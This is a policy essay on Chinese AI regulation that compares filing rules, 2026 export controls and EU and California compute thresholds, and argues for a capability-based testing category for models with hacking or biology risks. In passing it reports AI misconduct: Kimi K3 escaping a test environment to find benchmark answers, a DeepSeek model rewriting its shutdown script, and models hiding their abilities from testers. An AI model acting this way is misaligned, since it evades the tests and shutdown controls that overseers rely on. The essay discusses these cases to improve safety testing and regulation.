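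The position explanation also predicts that a category for leading models should appear once China has some. The Carnegie Endowment argues more broadly that Beijing loosens its rules when it feels technologically weak and tightens them when it feels strong, and that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored its confidence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports closed-door talks from June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The top-ten condition followed in October. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the country had gone from relying on imported technology to exporting it as well, so it needed to update its catalogue to stop core technology from leaking out.

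This is the best evidence for the explanation, but it shows a desire to protect valuable technology more than a fear of powerful models. 荣 traces the change partly to Manus, a Chinese-developed agent whose company moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026. Safety is also part of the official case for the controls. The Commerce Ministry cited the growing use of AI in sensitive fields, and *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reported concerns about "misuse and abuse". But a model that stayed inside China would not need an export licence, even if it were equally open to misuse.

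China's rise has had no such effect on the CAC's filing rules.

### Broad terms and later guidance

Chinese regulators often start with a broad rule and let standards bodies work out the details. The Carnegie Endowment cites an extreme example, the recommendation algorithm rules, which told platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", a requirement too vague to enforce. After the Interim Measures, TC260 supplied the pass rates and question banks that companies needed.

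This arrangement lets officials change course without rewriting a rule. A draft standard had required providers to use only filed foundation models. TC260 dropped that requirement in May 2024, and the CAC did not have to amend the Measures. Triolo and Schaefer thought that keeping the requirement could have amounted to a ban on foreign models, and concluded that regulators were more worried at that point about harming innovation.

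A preference for broad terms can't explain why the drafters avoided "frontier AI", which is one of the most flexible terms in the field. Its meaning changes with every major model release, and an agency could have used TC260 documents to specify which models counted each year. At most, the preference explains why the Measures have no fixed thresholds.

The export draft shows that the preference isn't universal either. It specifically covers tool-calling technology for agents that support at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one 90% of the time. The difference may come from the work each agency does. The CAC reviews services one by one and can leave hard cases to its reviewers, whereas an exporter has to know whether it needs a licence before signing a contract.

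### Whether the difference is only one of words

Loke makes the best case that both sides mean much the same thing. In his Shanghai speech, Xi distinguished between risks internal and external to AI systems, which Loke thinks overlaps with Western concerns about control, misalignment and misuse, "even if the language differs". Triolo likewise saw a change in how Chinese experts use 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety and security and has usually referred to public order. One leading safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me".

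Graylin left the same conference with a different impression. Contacts close to the regulators described "safety" as security and control of information, and paid comparatively little attention to weapons. Chinese laboratories largely did not prioritize loss of control, and treated safety as compliance with the rules. These private conversations took place two months before TC260 published its long passages on models that deceive testers and resist shutdown, so they are better evidence about companies than about what standard-setters now think.

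The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Loke was interpreting a speech by the head of state, while Graylin was describing what regulators and developers do in practice. Top leaders' concerns can take years to lead to testing or licensing requirements.

Even where Chinese and American worries about AI match, the assumptions behind them may differ. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that Americans debate whether frontier AI could threaten humanity, while Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. An official who holds that view can take loss of control seriously and still expect ordinary supervision to handle it, without a special class for the strongest models.

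The export draft settles part of the dispute by showing that a rule can cover leading models without using the word 前沿 ("frontier"). Foreign readers who search Chinese rules for "frontier" and find nothing may miss a clause that has a similar effect.

The draft doesn't require anyone to check whether a leading model is dangerous. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Officials therefore get a chance to look at some models before the rest of the world can download them. But none of the conditions that 荣 lists for large models concerns safety test results. A company could satisfy the filing rules on content and the export rules on technology transfer and still have no binding duty to find out whether its model can help someone attack a power grid.

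Some companies may test for this anyway. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 releases had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models. These figures show how little outsiders can learn about testing when publication is voluntary, but they don't establish that 813 models went untested, since companies could have run tests in private. The count also includes older models too weak to be very dangerous.

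Regulators could impose a duty to test without using the term 前沿 ("frontier"). According to AiSeek, the safety standards that China's economic planner described in November 2026 are meant partly for AI that might escape human control. If regulators made such standards mandatory for the strongest models, it would hardly matter whether the rules used the word.

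## What a category defined by capability would change

A rule that requires testing the strongest models has to define which models it covers. The export draft of October 2026 already contains two possible thresholds, 2 trillion parameters and 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) of compute. Its third condition, a place in the world's top ten, is a general capability threshold. A capability threshold written for safety would be narrower, covering models that reach a measured level of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers or helping someone work with a pathogen.

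### Four models under four triggers

The table below shows four hypothetical models of realistic size. The last column estimates the number of operations needed for training using a common rule of thumb, 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word, part of a word, or a short stretch of a gene.

| Model | Parameters | Active on each token | Training tokens | Training computation |
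|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot on a small model | 3 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Very capable model that only its developer uses | 3 trillion | 200 billion | 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Open-weight model with strong hacking skills | 750 billion | 40 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Small specialised biology model | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 FLOP |

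The next table borrows the two numerical lines from the export draft and treats them as if they were safety triggers.

| Model | Today's Chinese rules | Over 2 trillion parameters? | Over 10^26 FLOP? | Over a capability threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Filing or registration | No | No | No |
| Internal model | Nothing specific to AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rule requires tests before internal use |
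| Open-weight hacker | Filing for any public chatbot built on it; export registration if it ranks in the top ten | No | No | Yes |
| Biology model | Probably no filing; possible export limits | No | No | Yes, if the rule covers narrow models and tests biology |

Regulators pay the most attention to the chatbot today, but would pay it the least under the other triggers. Its operator must file because the chatbot is open to the public. A capability tier would be added to the filing requirement, so the operator's present duties would stay the same unless the CAC used the tier to justify reducing them.

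The Interim Measures exclude the internal model as long as the public in China can't use it. A compute threshold has an advantage here because a developer knows roughly how much computation it has booked before training starts, and could notify officials months before there is anything to test. A capability threshold covers this model only if the rule requires tests before staff begin to use it. If testing starts at release, the developer could run the model for a year, and a thief could copy it, before anyone outside the company knew what it could do.

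The open-weight model falls below both numerical thresholds, and something close to this has already happened. *GLM-5.3*, the model card for a system that Z.AI launched in August 2026, lists 753 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Kimi K3 scored 32.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also measured Kimi K3 at 32%, so that figure doesn't depend on a competitor's report. A threshold of 2 trillion parameters would cover Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.3, even though GLM-5.3 scored higher.

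Size doesn't distinguish GLM-5.3 from its predecessor either. GLM-5.2 has the same base model and scored 24.4. Z.AI got the whole improvement from post-training, the training done after a model's initial training on general data.

Under today's rules, the developer of such a model has to file any public chatbot it builds on the model, but the Interim Measures don't clearly treat publishing weights as a service. The export rules come closer to covering publication. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice from China's commerce and science ministries, already requires companies to register before they export any technology on the draft list. Once the list is final, though, open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence (自动许可), which would give officials a record of the release but would not involve judging its safety. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that approval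 would come almost as soon as a company applied.

The biology model is the hardest case. Suppose it proposes changes to viral proteins and its makers let researchers download it. The Interim Measures cover text, images, audio, video "or other content", which an official might interpret broadly enough to include protein sequences, but the filing tests check for content such as slander and separatism. China's Biosecurity Law (生物安全法), which is binding, regulates risky biotechnology research, so it applies more clearly to what a laboratory does with the model's suggestions than to the model itself.

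Two other provisions in the export draft are relevant. Xinhua reports that the five biomedical additions include technology for pathogenic microorganisms. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the ministries also want to restrict exports of large models trained on "important data" (重要数据), whatever their size, and ban exports of those trained on "core data" (核心数据). A model with a billion parameters might not count as "large", and neither provision applies while the technology stays in China. But basing controls on training data is a useful idea, because a small biology model's training data is a better early warning than its size, and officials can check it before anyone has designed a capability test.

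### The EU and California thresholds

The EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) are binding laws that use training computation to identify powerful models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Other criteria | The European Commission can designate a model below the line, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates |
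| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Status | Duties began on 2 August 2025; the Commission's power to fine began a year later | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The EU already defines its category by capability. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that it has them, but the developer can contest that.

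SB 53 has no such route for a model that is dangerous but takes little compute to train. Because of the revenue test, a start-up could also train a model above 10^26 operations and owe only the lighter duties. California does better on the internal model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the published frameworks have to cover internal use. Breaking its own framework can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues add that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation.

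The imaginary open-weight model, at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, falls below both lines. Heavy post-training might carry it over the European line, which is only about 40% higher. The biology model is far below both lines, and it isn't general enough for either law's category.

### Why a fixed compute line ages

As data and algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability. The speed of this change is uncertain and probably differs between abilities.

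The table shows how much computation it would take to match a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start. Both rates are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Years later | Falling 3-fold a year | Falling 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

Even at the slower rate, developers could match the original model with less than 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years, and at the faster rate in about one. A regulator who fixed the threshold at 10^26 FLOP because of what such a model could do would soon miss models with the same capabilities.

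A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 FLOP, and some of them will use it to train models well behind the leading ones. The threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, while dangerous models trained more efficiently fall below it.

Officials can revise a numerical threshold. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson promised to take technology off the export list once it is no longer advanced. That makes sense for export controls, because a rival gains little from outdated technology, but it would be a mistake in a safety rule, because a dangerous model stays dangerous after others overtake it.

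Compute is still useful as an early warning. A developer planning a training run above a set compute threshold could be required to notify the government and schedule tests, and the results could then determine its other obligations. Anderljung and colleagues proposed roughly this in 2023. The scheme would need a second trigger to cover models like GLM-5.3, such as a short test of hacking ability for any general model whose weights a company plans to publish.

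### GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's new policy

In the second half of 2026, three Chinese developers restricted their own models or promised to, though no Chinese rule sets a capability threshold for hacking. Their actions are a better guide to how a legal category might work than any of the draft laws.

Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to the model card, the model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. On 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access in the meantime, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

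Although the weights were held back, every subscriber to Z.AI's coding plan could use the hosted model from the first day, Yang reported in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.AI said it would spend the two weeks evaluating the model's safety and hardening it, to make it less useful for attack while keeping its value for defence. The company published the weights on 28 August. ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with over $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. Criminals will ignore a licence condition like this, though it may restrain a cloud company.

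The delay was meant to be temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Z.AI didn't publish scores from before and after the two weeks of hardening, so outsiders can't tell how much it achieved.

Moonshot did publish such a comparison. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October with the weights to follow in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

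| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, for comparison | 85.7% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. That is real restraint by a company under commercial pressure. In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Baptista (2026) links it to growing fear of AI-powered hacking. But the released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

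Moonshot's comparison also means that the company has trained a second, more dangerous model that it did not release. If Moonshot still has that model, it resembles the internal model in the table above, and no Chinese rule on generative AI services requires the company to guard it.

DeepSeek went further, at least in writing, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks on 3 December 2026. The policy is a company commitment with no legal force. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes how DeepSeek will grade each model in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

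| Tier | Ability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Ethics committee approval, and an analysis that documents a safety margin below the red lines |

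DeepSeek approves online service and open weights separately, so it can offer a model through its website without letting anyone download it.

Applying these tiers to the other two companies' models exposes a weakness. On Moonshot's test, the uncut K3.1 Pro beat V4.1-Flash, the strongest open model on Constantin's list, and would have been at least L2. The released version could exploit four out of five real flaws, but it would have been L1, which needs only standard procedures, because a rival had already published the slightly better V4.1-Flash. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same problem in Western companies' frameworks, several of which measure risk against competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

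### Who tests, and when

The developer has to run the first tests because nobody else has the model early enough, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. DeepSeek addresses this conflict by keeping its safety evaluation team organisationally independent of the team that manages releases. That helps, but both teams still work for the same company. A legal category would need an outside laboratory to repeat the most important tests, with the power to demand access to the weights.

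CAISI's test of Kimi K3 suggests that repeating tests is practical. CAISI got nearly the same ExploitBench score for the model as Z.AI did, without having to trust either Z.AI or Moonshot. This was possible because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. To test an internal model, a Chinese laboratory would need a legal right to enter the developer's building, or at least to access its server. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most relevant experience but, as far as outsiders can tell, no such right.

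Tests can take place before training, before internal use or before release, and each point allows different decisions.

- Before training there is no model to examine. Officials can only look at the computation, the data and the developer's plans, and ask whether it can protect what it is about to build.
- Before internal use, testers can measure abilities while only a few people have access. This is the last chance to improve security before the model becomes worth stealing.
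- Before release, testers can examine the finished product. For open weights, this is the last point at which a decision can still be reversed.

GLM-5.3 supports the case for testing during post-training as well. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, so testing the base model again would have shown nothing new, and the jump in hacking ability surprised even the company. A rule could require a new test whenever a developer trains a model much further in a risky area. Similarly, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft law would require a company to renew its permit if technical improvements changed the risks.

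### Which abilities

DeepSeek's four areas are close to the red lines in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework and would be a reasonable starting list for a regulator. A ranking of general ability would be a poor substitute. ITHome reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of general ability, and tied with Kimi K3 as the best open model. The top-ten condition in the export draft would probably treat the two models alike, despite the wide gap between their ExploitBench scores.

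The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for the gap. US officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about offensive hacking, so those outputs would contain little on the subject. If that is right, a model can catch up in general ability while staying behind in a dangerous one, and later training can close the gap quickly, as the jump from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro shows.

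The choice of test within an area matters almost as much. These are three models' scores on two hacking benchmarks, from Z.AI's model card:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

All three models score similarly on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scores higher than one of the leading closed models, but GLM-5.3 is far behind on ExploitBench. Under DeepSeek's tiers, GLM-5.3 would be L3 based on CyberGym and L2 based on ExploitBench. A regulator should prefer the test closest to the harm, which here means developing attacks, and should replace it when most models approach full marks.

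A threshold also needs to refer to something fixed. "The best model of its time" is useful for deciding which models to examine most closely. For deciding what a company may publish, it works better to describe the harm, such as a model being able to take over a well-defended company network without expert help. TC260's working group could then turn that description into tests and update them every few months without changing the rule. Companies haven't solved this problem either. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, and every company got less than 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

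### Which agency

The CAC is the obvious candidate to administer such a category, because it runs the filing system and can already refuse a filing number. It could also add a stricter grade under the Interim Measures for services built on very capable models. But that grade couldn't cover models that aren't used to provide a service to the public, such as those used only inside a company and perhaps those released as published weights.

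The Commerce Ministry can regulate published weights because anyone abroad can download them. It also has an incentive to consider a model's value to the Chinese economy before its danger to anyone. Gradient Flow reports that the options under discussion in mid-2026 ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The strictest option would have denied foreigners access to those models but left them available to every Chinese user.

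MIIT supervises the industry, and its research institute, CAICT, already tests for deception and loss of control. MIIT would need new legal powers to inspect unreleased models, which the State Council could provide in an administrative regulation. The State Council could then make MIIT responsible for models before release and the CAC responsible for public services, with TC260 writing the tests for both. Dividing the work among three bodies would be clumsy, but MIIT would be clearly responsible for unreleased models, which no body is today.

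### What follows a bad result

A category defined by capability is useful only if crossing its threshold changes what a developer is allowed to do. Four consequences would cover most cases, each suited to different models.

Staged release fits models whose main danger is hacking, because defenders can use the extra weeks to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. Axios reports Z.AI's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity. Two weeks is a short time to repair that many. A rule could tie the length of the delay to how many serious flaws the software's owners had fixed, instead of letting the developer choose a date to suit its marketing.

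Protecting the weights matters most for the internal model and for versions like the uncut K3.1 Pro. If someone steals the weights, the effect is much like that of an open release that nobody decided on. A rule could limit who may copy the files, and it could require the developer to log access and have outsiders try to break in.

Incident reports would help officials learn about dangers that the tests missed. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Officials could learn a lot from such an event about what a model might do elsewhere, even though the event itself does little damage. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A Chinese rule could adopt those deadlines and combine them with TC260's existing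 guide to grading AI emergencies.

Refusal should be rare. It would apply where testers find that a model crosses a red line and the developer can't reduce the risk. For a hosted model, refusal could last until the safeguards improve. For open weights, which can be run without safeguards outside the model, it might have to last longer. The biology model might call for something in between, such as access only for laboratories already permitted to handle the pathogens concerned.

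### Objections and replies

Tests can understate a model's abilities when the tester gives it too little time or the wrong tools, and an attacker may be more patient. On ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit. Agarwal (2026) audited Kimi K3 in two set-ups and found that the results differed too much for single scores to be a stable basis for policy. The set-ups differed in several ways, including the filter and whether the model reasoned before answering, so the audit doesn't show which difference mattered most.

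This is a reason to regulate the testing method as well as the score. A rule can require testers to allow long time limits, provide good tools, switch off safeguards and try to retrain the model for harm. It can also set the threshold below the level that worries officials. DeepSeek has promised to test without its external guardrails before any open-weight release. It had some reason to, because Concordia AI had just found that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them.

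Models may also detect that they are being tested and hide what they can do, as TC260 warned in September. This is the most serious objection, and nobody has a complete answer to it. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, and compare its results with what its general ability would predict. Kimi K3's low hacking score would have been suspicious by that last standard, even if the training data is a more likely explanation. When a gap has no good explanation, a regulator can put the model in the higher grade until the developer finds one. Hiding capabilities would not affect a trigger based on size or compute, which is another reason to keep a compute threshold as the first trigger.

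Most small companies would need only a first check, though some might struggle to pay the specialists needed for a full biology evaluation. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so a first check for hacking ability could take less work than the thousands of questions and data samples that a filing already requires. A company that builds on another developer's model could rely on that developer's results unless it trained the model further in a dangerous area. A capability tier could reduce overall costs if the CAC simplified filing for clearly weak models. The burden would then fall mainly on a few developers the size of Alibaba or DeepSeek.

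Some people think controls on open weights are pointless, because nobody can recall a model after release and someone in another country will soon publish an equivalent. Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used GLM-5.3. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

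The first half of this objection is the best reason to test before release, because a test can't change anything afterward. The second half is stronger. If Beijing delayed a model by two months and an American or French company published a similar one the next week, the delay would achieve little. But the leading open models are Chinese for now, so a Chinese rule would affect what the world can download more than almost any other country's rule would. A few months' delay would also give hospitals and power companies time to patch their systems.

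Delaying a model's release also keeps it from people who would use it for defense. According to Axios, the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails had stopped American models from helping. Giving vetted defenders early access, as Z.AI did, solves much of this problem, but many people who defend small networks will never be on a list of partners.

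It is also possible that China's existing tools are enough. The CAC can refuse a service, the Commerce Ministry can restrict exports, the police can prosecute hackers, and officials can call a company's executives in for a talk without any published rule. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts were warning that tighter regulation of open weights might be imminent. The regulation that arrived in October was mild by that standard, with automatic licences for open-sourcing. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

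The existing tools are probably enough for the public chatbot. They may also work for a well-known company with a well-known model, because officials can call the company. They work badly when officials don't know there is anything to ask about. The filing and export rules give them no way to learn that a model in private use could break into a power grid, or that a biology model with a billion parameters could make a virus more dangerous.
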